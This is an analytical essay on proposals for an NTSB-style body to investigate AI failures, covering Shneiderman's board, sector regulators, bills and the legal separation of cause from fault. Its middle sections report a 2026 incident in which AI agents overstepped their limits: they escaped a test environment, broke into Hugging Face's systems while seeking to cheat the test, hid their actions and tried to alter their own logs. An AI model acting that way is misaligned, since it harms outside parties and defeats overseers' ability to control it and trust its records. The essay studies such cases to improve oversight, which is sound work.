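# Proposals for an NTSB-style independent body to investigate AI failures

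## The NTSB and Ben Shneiderman's proposed board for algorithms

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates plane crashes, train derailments and other transport accidents. It states why each accident happened and recommends changes, but it cannot order them. Since 2016, researchers and policy groups have proposed a similar body to investigate failures of artificial intelligence (AI). The proposals began with Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, who called for a "National Algorithms Safety Board". Many more followed after July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

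### How the NTSB works

In 1967, Congress brought the federal transport agencies together in a new Department of Transportation (DOT) and created the NTSB within it. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 made the board a separate body from 1975. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure write in *National Transportation Safety Board Reauthorization* (2022) that Congress did this because the DOT regulates much of the transport system, so an accident may point to a failing of the DOT itself.

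Five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, lead the agency, but seats can be vacant. When the vice chairman, Michael Graham, announced his retirement in August 2026, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026) noted that it would leave three members unless someone else took a seat before 2 October. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) puts the staff at 416 on 30 September 2025, down from 445 in fiscal year 2024, and annual funding at $145 million. The request for 2027 is $187 million, but $42 million of that would pay for moving the headquarters. With this staff and funding, the agency leads or supports investigations of more than 1,300 new domestic accidents and incidents a year.

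A major investigation starts when a "Go Team" travels to the site and sets up a command post. At a first meeting, according to NTSB guidance (2024), the team names the "parties" to the investigation and divides the work into groups. An NTSB investigator heads each group, and the parties supply its other members. After an air accident, the NTSB explains, the parties generally include the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, along with the airline, the crew's unions and the manufacturers. The groups collect facts, and the agency sometimes holds a public hearing to gather more. NTSB staff then analyse the facts without the parties, who may submit their own analyses, according to slides published by the National Academies. The staff reconstruct the sequence of events and draft a report with a probable cause. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* describes the last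 step, in which either the head of the relevant office approves the report or the board adopts it at a public meeting. The 99 reports that the board itself approved from 2016 to 2020 came out an average of 20.3 months after the event.

Four features of the NTSB recur in the proposals for AI. Independence means the investigator belongs to neither the industry nor the department that regulates it. A probable cause is the NTSB's formal statement of why an accident happened, and it assigns no legal fault. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process* describes the proceedings as fact-finding with "no adverse parties". The party system lets companies and other organisations with technical knowledge of an accident help establish the facts under NTSB supervision. A safety recommendation is a published request for a specific change, which the recipient may decline.

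### The article of 2016

Shneiderman's article appeared on 29 November 2016 in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. It discusses the danger of "faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms". He uses "algorithm" broadly, for software that makes or steers decisions, including machine learning. He argued that algorithms need independent oversight because they are "increasingly vital to national economies, defense, and healthcare systems", as quoted in Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars*.

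The phrase "faulty, biased, or malicious" covers three different problems. A faulty algorithm fails at its task. A biased one may do its task well on average and still treat some people unfairly, and a malicious one works as its maker intended, to someone's harm. The examples cited in connection with the proposal are mostly faults. Quartz mentions stock market "flash crashes", in which prices plunge and recover within minutes, and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, which it attributes to an autopilot failure, although French investigators found that ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew then stalled the aircraft. Shneiderman (2021), in *Human Centered AI*, lists deadly failures of autonomous missile systems in the second Iraq War, fatal accidents with self-driving cars and the two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners. For bias, he cites decisions about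 who gets a mortgage, a job or parole.

Only some of these look like accidents. A crash is obvious and has a date and a place, but a biased lending model may turn away thousands of applicants before anyone compares the refusals, and it leaves no crash site for a Go Team to visit. That may be one reason why the article proposes three forms of independent oversight, which act at different times, rather than investigation alone. The slides of a lecture that Shneiderman gave the following May, *Algorithmic Accountability* (2017), illustrate each form with an existing institution.

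Planning oversight comes before anyone puts an algorithm to use. Shneiderman compared it to zoning boards in Science Friday's *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?* (2017). The board reviews the plans for a house before the builder starts, and an inspector later certifies that people may live in it. Widely used algorithms that could do damage would go through a similar process. Shneiderman expected the equivalent of building codes to take a decade or more to develop, industry by industry.

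Continuous monitoring takes place while the algorithm is running. The example in the slides is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which supervises banks while they do business. Retrospective analysis of disasters comes last, after a failure, and the example is the NTSB.

The National Algorithms Safety Board takes its name from the third of these institutions, and its most familiar task would be the NTSB's, which is to investigate serious failures, publish the findings and recommend improvements. Shneiderman accepted that the board could begin as a voluntary body led by industry. He also wanted it to have legal power to investigate, and wanted its members to check later whether anyone had followed their recommendations. A voluntary board could only be a first stage, because it could not compel companies to hand over documents, and those with the most to hide would have the most reason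 not to join.

The proposed board would have a broader role than the NTSB, the agency it is modelled on. The NTSB does some work without waiting for a crash, such as conducting safety studies, and it may evaluate how well other agencies protect travellers. But it does not approve aircraft designs or supervise airlines; the FAA does both. A zoning board can refuse a permit, and the Federal Reserve can order a bank to change its conduct, but Congress has withheld such powers from the NTSB. Quartz described the new board as providing "both ongoing and retroactive oversight", which goes beyond what the NTSB does for transport.

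A single board that combined all three forms of oversight could end up investigating itself. If it reviewed a medical algorithm before release and monitored it in hospitals, and the algorithm then harmed patients, the board would have to ask whether its own review had been careless. Congress removed the NTSB from the DOT to avoid that position. Shneiderman recognized that the forms differ in kind. When a caller to Science Friday suggested a professional society instead of a regulator, he answered that planning oversight is closer to regulation, but that the NTSB is not a regulator and a body which only investigated would be worth having by itself.

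### Later versions of the proposal

In the 2017 lecture, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, Shneiderman left the board's powers undecided. His slides list the degree of independence, subpoena power (the legal authority to compel documents and testimony) and the power to enforce recommendations, but don't specify how much of each the board should have. Ten days later, the host of Science Friday asked him whether the board would have real power. He replied that it would need enough to carry out investigations, "possibly subpoena power", as well as an open process and public reports that others could criticise. He left open whether anyone would have to follow its recommendations.

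Shneiderman was firmer about liability, and wanted to eliminate the "hold harmless" clauses in most software contracts, which free developers from liability for failures. His slides also call for "open adversarial reviews", which fits poorly with the NTSB model, since the agency's proceedings have no adverse parties and do not aim to assign blame. The two approaches can be combined if courts decide who pays and the board decides only what happened, as in transport, but Shneiderman did not work out that division in the lecture or the interview.

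By 2019, Shneiderman had changed his proposal for the board. At an Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence policy workshop in Seattle, he said it might not work exactly like the NTSB, GeekWire reported. It could instead be a "SWAT team" of algorithm specialists who join other agencies' investigations in health care, highway safety, financial markets or consumer protection. This would be a much smaller undertaking than creating a new agency with its own jurisdiction. He also called for "a flight data recorder for every algorithm", since investigators can do little without a record of what the system did. In the earlier radio interview, he had said that there was no standard for how algorithms should log their use, and that investigators lacked the tools to find patterns of failure in logs of a million or a billion lines.

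The next version of the proposal puts little emphasis on a board. Shneiderman (2020), in *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*, sorts fifteen measures into three levels. Teams of developers should build reliable systems, using measures such as audit trails and bias testing. Organisations should cultivate safety through their management, including extensive reporting of failures and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). Industries should submit to independent oversight by government, accounting firms, insurers, civil society groups, and professional organisations and research institutes. The list does not mention the National Algorithms Safety Board by name. Government is only one of the fifteen entries, though a later review of the field, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), presents it as a fourth level.

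A 2021 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, led by Gregory Falco of Johns Hopkins University with Shneiderman as second author, went further in the same direction. According to *How Can We Make AI Safe?* (2021), published by UMIACS, Shneiderman's own institute at Maryland, the team proposed independent audits in three parts. Companies would first assess a system's risks. They would then design audit trails that, like a flight recorder, capture a failure in enough detail for someone to reconstruct it. The third part was enforcement, which would come mostly from outside any new agency. Insurers could offer lower premiums to makers of self-driving cars with documented safety records, and courts could clarify who is responsible for what. The team modeled the audits on financial auditing, which companies do annually and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) backs.

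Shneiderman (2023) returned to the original idea in *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?*, published in The Hill, a Washington political newspaper. He asks whether a board could do for algorithms what the NTSB has done for civil aviation. He also asks whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the SEC, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the big accounting firms or insurers could take on the task. Insurers already give the construction industry guidance on safer buildings.

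These candidates could replace some parts of the 2016 proposal better than others. Auditors can check a system before and during its use, which covers much of planning oversight and monitoring, and insurers can reward caution. Neither has an evident reason to investigate a disaster for the public's benefit, as the NTSB does. An accounting firm works for the company that pays it, and an insurer investigates a claim to find out how much it owes, so a rival company with the same flaw in its product may never hear what went wrong. The federal agencies do act for the public, and leaving the matter to them is the most serious alternative.

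### Should each sector's regulator handle its own algorithms?

New and Castro (2018) made that case five years before the essay in The Hill, in *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. They understood Shneiderman's board as a body that would audit, monitor and license algorithms. They grouped it with proposals for a general regulator and rejected them all.

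New and Castro first argue that regulators need to know the field in which an algorithm is used. Harm in consumer finance differs from harm in health care, which is why governments have separate regulators for the two. In their view, putting one agency in charge of all algorithmic decisions makes no more sense than putting one in charge of all human decisions. As a precedent, they cite the growth of the internet in the 1990s, when the United States created no internet agency and left telecommunications to the FCC, online commerce to the Federal Trade Commission, and other parts to other agencies. They accept that many regulators lack staff who understand algorithms, but reply that a new agency would have the same trouble hiring them. They add that creating a regulator for all algorithms would wrongly suggest that all algorithms are equally risky.

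They want existing regulators to hold accountable the operator, the firm or public body that uses the algorithm, with penalties that grow with intent and harm. They think even this will seldom be necessary. A bank with a flawed lending model, for example, has its own reasons to fix the model because it loses money on bad loans or turns away good customers.

This is a strong argument against a licensing authority for all software. It is much weaker against an investigator, because the NTSB already investigates accidents in aviation, railways and shipping, which have different regulators. According to the House committee's staff, Congress expected a single organisation with a clear mission to do more for safety than the agencies for each mode of transport working separately. The NTSB keeps specialist knowledge by running separate offices for aviation, highways, marine accidents, and railways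 and pipelines. A train and a ship have more in common than a parole decision and a cancer diagnosis, though, so a board for algorithms would need to employ or borrow a wider range of specialists than the NTSB has.

Shneiderman's "SWAT team" is one way for agencies to borrow software experts, who would combine their knowledge with the host agency's knowledge of medicine or lending. If people who can work out why an algorithm failed are as hard to hire as New and Castro say, it seems better to keep them together and lend them out than to have every regulator compete for a few. Georgetown Law (2024) proposed a related design, a central federal oversight board for digital systems that would support the agencies' monitoring without replacing the agencies.

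The internet precedent is also dated, because New and Castro wrote when the typical algorithm under debate did one job, such as scoring loan applicants, for one kind of user. A hospital, a bank and a court can now all run software built on the same general-purpose model. If a new version of that model has a fault, each regulator sees only the cases in its own field, which may be too few to reveal a pattern. A policy that focuses on operators also draws attention away from the model's developer, where the common cause lies. Some failures, including the Hugging Face break-in, do not clearly fall under any sector regulator.

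New and Castro concede part of this gap. An operator has little incentive to find an error that harms the person being judged and not the operator. A biased parole system, for example, hurts the prisoners it wrongly keeps inside but barely affects the courts, and they grant that existing law may not respond quickly or well enough. Shneiderman raised the case of disinformation made with AI at the Seattle workshop. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 relieves online platforms of responsibility for what their users post, even though such disinformation might seem a matter for the FCC. He thought that Congress might need to change the section, or that it needed a fresh interpretation. An investigator with no regulatory power could at least establish, without waiting for either, how a disinformation campaign had worked.

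The sector approach should work best in medicine because the FDA has long experience reviewing products, but Scientific American reported that many medical algorithms in use did not need the agency's approval. The article also describes a sepsis-detection algorithm, used at more than 100 health systems, that failed at diagnosis, and software that discouraged necessary referrals to complex care for millions of Black patients. In *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, Price finds that reporting after release is also incomplete. If an AI system clearly injures a particular patient, someone might report it to the FDA. But the regular reporting channels don't cover worse performance on one group of patients or a tool that fits badly into the way a hospital works, and a hospital that notices such a problem has no obvious way to tell others.

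Price's evidence counts against leaving everything to the sector regulator, but it is also a problem for Shneiderman's proposal. The NTSB rarely has to search for accidents, because an aircraft crash is obvious. When medical AI errs, Price writes, "it often goes unnoticed", so a board that only investigated could not open a case until a hospital, a patient or the developer reported the error.

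## Who investigates, and with what power to obtain evidence

A board can explain a reported failure only if its investigators have no reason to soften the findings and can obtain the evidence. Advocates of an NTSB for AI tend to ask for both when they call for "independence", but an investigator can have one without the other.

An investigator needs independence and access to evidence. Independence means freedom from control by the company, its regulator and the government of the day. Otherwise a president could end an inquiry because it embarrasses the administration. Access means subpoena power and the right to open a case without asking permission, and the law gives the NTSB both. Both requirements matter because a company's own engineers can see everything but answer to the company, and an independent university researcher may see only press releases.

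### The investigations of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software, in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet connection. Hundreds of copies of the models, working as agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), got out of that environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

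OpenAI investigated first. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI writes in its technical report that its staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. It also invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

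Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period the team could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and on 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions. Most concerned the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the last one, whether the design of the test had contributed.

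The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether the company's investigation and planned repairs were adequate. An NTSB investigator would want to ask about all of these. According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, made some repairs, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. An investigator would also want to ask why staff let the first test continue and who decided that it was safe to resume. The public has only OpenAI's account, which METR did not see before publication and did not check.

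The team read, or had software read, about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did, including the reasoning the models wrote down as they worked, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. It also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a far more complete set. But the team could only request data and could not search the company's systems itself. It also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and closed even to its own researchers.

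METR's records were missing a small share of the agents' activity. The agents had tried to alter their own logs, and although METR found no sign that they had erased anything, it could not rule this out. The team also had far more text than three people could read, so it gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the breach. METR found that these agents made errors and sometimes described the attackers' conduct too favorably, and it was not confident that it would have noticed if they had lied. A government board with subpoena power would face the same problem, because it could obtain more records than its staff could read. If only the company's own model can read them quickly, the board still depends on the company, so it would benefit from having analysis tools from another source.

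OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the scope and terms of the work. METR states that the report notes any important removals. In a footnote, METR admits that its team knew a serious investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected its judgment in drafting the report and negotiating the redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that they are wrong. Still, unlike NTSB investigators, those who need a company's invitation have to consider whether they will be invited again.

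In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited press reports that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data from only a single week. The one-week figure is roughly right, since the agreed period was eighteen days but nearly all the material dated from the last seven. The office also cited researchers' later discovery of nearly 20,000 posts as a sign that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

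METR had asked for more than it got. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside researchers lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse the training data. By then, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

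Companies can object that such access would expose trade secrets. OpenAI cited intellectual property in limiting how much of the models' raw reasoning METR could quote. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, replies that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. Her comparison suggests that access is possible, but leaves open how much an investigator may publish. A model's training methods may be easier to copy from a written description than a jet engine is.

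### Calls for a public investigation

After the breach, a coalition of policy and safety groups wrote to the Trump administration, calling it a "warning shot" and asking for an independent investigation with help from outside auditors. The investigation would examine how the breach happened, whether safeguards and reporting were adequate, and how to prevent another. The signatories included people from FAR.AI, Palisade Research, the Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen. MacKenzie summarises the letter in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

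The letter asked for one investigation rather than a new agency. A single investigation would have been quicker, and someone other than OpenAI would have set its scope. But the White House would have chosen the investigators and decided what to publish.

In a September Guardian article, quoted at length in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a permanent federal body modeled on the NTSB. They argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the breach, and that, as far as they know, those who did examine it did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Their proposed body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR. They make subpoena power central, whereas Shneiderman had called it only a possibility.

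They also offer the companies some protection. Investigations would open only on clear triggers and cover only the incident that triggered them, the law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that several did not investigate the same event. But METR's agreement with OpenAI was also limited to one incident, so METR could not ask whether the breach was part of a pattern. A board could avoid this problem if it could also study several incidents together, as the NTSB does in its safety studies.

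Some officials already have the power to compel evidence. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in August. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that the subpoena rests on a state law against deceptive trade practices and makes sixteen requests, including one for the name of every employee who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test. The subpoena provides access to evidence, but the investigation lacks much of the rest of the NTSB model. The attorney general is an elected official who enforces the law, and his announcement accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight" before the company had answered. The subpoena may well uncover useful facts, but consumer protection law focuses the inquiry on whether OpenAI deceived anyone, and the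 breach raises other questions.

### Which failures would trigger an investigation

Federal law requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aircraft accident, so there is no need to argue about whether a crash qualifies. AI law has no equally simple test. Zaheed Kara's brief for the research organisation GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published on 18 September 2026, uses the Hugging Face breach as its main example of what the current rules miss.

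California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that state officials said the breach did not meet the threshold. The law's definitions may explain why. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can qualify too, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This clause probably came closest to covering the breach, since the agents at OpenAI tried to hide what they were doing. But the breach physically hurt nobody, and officials could reasonably read the law as excluding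 it.

The EU's threshold is lower. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Fortune (2026) gives the deadlines as 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents. OpenAI did notify the EU about the breach. According to GovAI, however, the rules do not require an independent outside investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The Act makes the provider responsible for documenting and correcting an incident. The Commission may evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do so, which makes an outside inquiry possible. But the Commission would run that inquiry, and would have little reason to ask whether its own supervision had been at fault.

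Kara makes seven recommendations. Three would broaden what the rules cover: companies should report near misses, they should report incidents in training, testing and internal use as well as after release, and sufficiently serious cases of either kind should lead to an independent investigation. Two concern evidence. The law should specify which data developers must preserve, and agents should be easier to trace to whoever is running them. Another is a trial of safe harbor, a promise not to use early and candid reports against the reporter. The last would require companies to plan their repairs and have someone check that they make them and share the lessons.

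The proposals on evidence deserve more attention than they usually get, because records of an AI incident can disappear through routine deletion or be changed by an agent. A subpoena that arrives months later can obtain only what the company has kept. Aircraft wreckage, by contrast, stays on the ground, and operators have a legal duty to preserve it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July. METR writes that by then agents had gained powers over the system that probably made it feasible to delete or edit messages.

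*Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Representative Moran's office, describes a House bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the secretary of commerce. These reports would give a board cases to investigate if the department passed them on.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried to copy the NTSB for computer security. In May 2021, President Biden signed an executive order calling for a board to review significant cyber incidents, as PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* reported. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022. Its part-time members came from federal agencies and private companies, and its first deputy chair was a Google executive. The board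 had no subpoena power and reviewed only what companies chose to show it.

Even so, the board published one sharply critical report in April 2024, on a break-in at Microsoft in which hackers linked to China had read the email of senior US officials. The report concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published a mistaken explanation of how the hackers got in, and had corrected it only after the board's repeated questions. Microsoft cooperated, perhaps because the federal government is one of its largest customers, but a small AI developer with no government contracts might not.

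The Cyber Safety Review Board's industry members understood the systems under review, but some worked for competitors of the companies that the board was examining. The NTSB also relies on industry experts, but its own members do not work for airlines. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs reviewed the board's record in a January 2024 hearing, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, whose full title includes the phrase "enduring questions".

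The board ended in January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees in the first days of the new Trump administration. The dismissals stopped the board's investigation into how hackers linked to China had broken into American telephone companies. The board had lacked one of the three kinds of independence, independence from the government of the day, because a president had created it by order and no act of Congress protected it.

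### The bills of 2026

Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would put a successor into law. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to one party. These rules nearly match the NTSB's. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ its own engineers and forensic experts. It would work separately from regulators and "without assigning legal fault or liability".

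The board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight. The supply-chain provision would probably cover the Hugging Face breach, even if it didn't count as an attack on critical infrastructure, because many developers get models and data from the company. A biased lending model or a faulty medical algorithm would fall outside the bill. The board would therefore be much narrower than Shneiderman's, and easier to staff. Johnson adds that it would coordinate with the secretary of commerce, a member of the president's cabinet. It matters how closely they would work together, particularly if the Commerce Department also received the incident reports and in effect became the industry's regulator.

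A second bill has support from both parties. DiMolfetta (2026) reported it on 18 November in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, along with proposals for safeguards on the federal government's own AI agents and for closer coordination between technology providers and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Bipartisan support could help, since Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But if Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

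### Could a new board stay independent?

An act of Congress would protect a board from the fate of the Cyber Safety Review Board, because a president cannot abolish a statutory board by memo. It may protect the board's members less. The law allows a president to remove an NTSB member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in May 2025 the White House dismissed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's Democratic vice chairman, and he sued.

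That same month, the Supreme Court let the president's dismissal of members of two other independent agencies stand while lawsuits continued. One agency deals with labour disputes and the other with the rights of federal employees. In September 2025 the Court also let the dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member stand during litigation, and agreed to reconsider a 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect such officials. Drafters in Congress therefore can't safely assume that courts will uphold fixed terms and limits on removal.

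Members of an investigative board arguably have a stronger legal claim to protection from dismissal than members of most agencies. The Court's May 2025 order stressed that the two agencies exercise considerable executive power. A body that only finds facts and makes recommendations exercises much less, so the NTSB's lack of enforcement powers might help to shield its members. This argument may persuade a court, but it did not prevent Brown's dismissal, and a member who won a lawsuit after two years would still have missed the investigations held in that time.

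A president can also weaken a board by leaving seats empty. The NTSB needs three members for a quorum, and Graham's retirement could leave it with exactly three. Without a quorum, its career staff can keep collecting evidence, but the board cannot adopt a major report.

Advocates can reply that the alternative to an imperfect board is an inquiry that the company controls. A president may interfere with a few politically important cases, but a developer has an interest in every case involving its own models. I find this reply convincing, but only for a board whose statute requires it to open certain cases and publish the evidence by a deadline, so that a president could not suppress an investigation just by dismissing a member.

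### Congress or voluntary disclosure instead

Congress could also investigate itself, without a new body. Its committees already have subpoena power, do not answer to the president, and can turn what they learn into law. Toh (2026) argues in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, that the government should examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. After Democrats won the House in November, Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that they planned to investigate AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

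The power belongs to the majority, though. Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan wrote to OpenAI after the breach, when their party was in the minority, and Ryan said the company had refused to answer their questions about similar cases, according to Fortune. In the letter, from the Office of Representative Casar, they complained that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs and called for a full investigation into its "culpability". Culpability is a proper subject for Congress, but the NTSB's subject is different, and a company that expects questions about culpability at a public hearing will prepare its witnesses accordingly. Committees also have few staff who could analyse a thousand long transcripts, and an inquiry can end when the majority changes. They seem better suited to investigating why the government failed to act than why a model behaved as it did.

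The main arguments for voluntary disclosure are speed and goodwill. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national hub where AI companies and whistleblowers could report incidents, probably under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that does not regulate the industry. The Hugging Face case offers some support for the voluntary approach, since METR published its findings four weeks after agreeing on the terms, far sooner than the NTSB finishes a major report. A company that contests a subpoena in court can delay an inquiry for longer than METR's investigation lasted.

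But voluntary disclosure works best for incidents that a company knows about and is willing to discuss. OpenAI's agents also breached an Australian government statistics portal in June 2026. Johnson reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Australia's prime minister said the company did not tell his government until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general email inbox.

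## Finding causes without blame, with the company's help

A subpoena can get investigators an AI company's logs, but they will often need the company's engineers to explain them. The NTSB has the same problem with aircraft, so it makes the manufacturer a party to the investigation. Without the manufacturer's help, the board would often have to guess at the cause. The board also states a probable cause without deciding who is at fault. If it ruled on fault, the manufacturer's lawyers would tell its engineers to say as little as possible.

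### How the law separates cause from fault

Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code bars any part of an NTSB accident report from being "admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages" over the matters it covers. A family suing an airline cannot show the jury the board's finding of probable cause, nor can the airline use that finding to blame the pilot.

The rule protects the board's conclusions but not the underlying facts. The federal regulations in eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* distinguish the board's report, which litigants may not use, from the investigators' factual reports, which they may. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech. Co.*, one side argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation is admissible, but the court still struck the board's report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB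 Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. The rule also covers only civil suits for damages, not criminal trials.

The EU's 2010 aviation regulation (reproduced by Gibraltar Laws) makes prevention the sole objective of a safety investigation. As a result, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), nobody may use information from a major aviation investigation to punish individuals or sue organisations, though courts can order disclosure in some cases. Safety teams inside companies similarly tend to keep what staff tell them out of disciplinary proceedings, so that people will speak openly.

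### Who may take part, and on what terms

The NTSB chooses the parties to an investigation. Only the FAA, in aviation, and the Coast Guard, at sea, have a legal right to take part. Any other organisation must have had employees, operations or products involved in the accident, and must offer expertise that the investigators need.

Each company participant signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which excludes anyone in a legal position and anyone who represents claimants or insurers. The attached guidance also excludes most executives and, except in extremely rare cases, outside consultants. Participants take direction from the NTSB and may not withhold anything relevant. They help document the evidence, and before leaving the scene they sign their group's notes, noting any unresolved objections. The NTSB investigator who leads the group then drafts a factual report and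 asks the members for comments, but does not need their agreement.

Participants need the NTSB's permission to share information with anyone outside the investigation, including their own colleagues. A manufacturer that needs to warn its customers of a danger must first show the NTSB a draft of the warning. The limits on sharing facts inside the company normally end with the fact-finding stage, but a party may not comment publicly on possible causes until the board adopts its report.

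Parties take no part in the analysis because each has a stake in the result. An engine maker knows best how a worn turbine blade should look, but it would rather the board found poor maintenance than poor design. Parties may propose findings, and the NTSB's *The Party System* explains that these go into the public docket, where anyone can read them. Nobody from a party may speak to the board members during the meeting where they decide.

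An AI board could adopt most of these rules, but the restriction on consultants would hurt it. Apart from a developer's own staff, outside evaluators such as METR may be the only people with experience testing its models. The board would have to hire them or admit them on separate terms.

### Would developers speak more freely?

The case for copying the NTSB's practice of finding causes without blame, and with the company's help, rests on two premises. Investigators need the developer's knowledge to explain what a model did, and developers will share it freely only if doing so does not add to their liability. If both hold, the search for causes should stay separate from any proceeding that punishes the developer or awards damages.

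The premise about candour is the weaker one, and the NTSB's practice does not fully support it. Parties acknowledge in writing that the facts they help gather may be used in litigation, and they promise not to claim privilege there over records they received through the investigation. Companies take part anyway because they learn early what went wrong, can correct mistakes in the record, and don't want to leave the account to other parties. The NTSB can also subpoena them if they refuse. A safe harbor like the one GovAI proposes would protect a company's report itself, which is more protection than an NTSB party gets.

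In a 2026 article in the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology*, Michael Chatzipanagiotis looked to aviation for insights into incident reporting and investigation under the EU's AI Act. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) also draws lessons for AI governance from aviation safety reporting.

Unlike aviation rules, Article 73 of the EU AI Act does not separate investigation from enforcement. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national regulators within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died, or two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The European Commission's draft guidance on the article, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), lists making providers take responsibility for their products as one purpose of reporting. The provider also carries out the investigation. According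 to the law firm Freshfields, it must start without delay and inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) cite the Act's reliance on industry self-regulation as one sign that it can be ill-suited to AI agents.

A provider investigates itself and reports to a body that can penalise it, so it has reason to describe the incident as narrowly as it can. The regulator still needs prompt notice, because it may have to order a dangerous system off the market. One workable approach would be to send the regulator a short notice at once and leave the fuller, more candid explanation for separate investigators.

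### The Uber crash in Tempe

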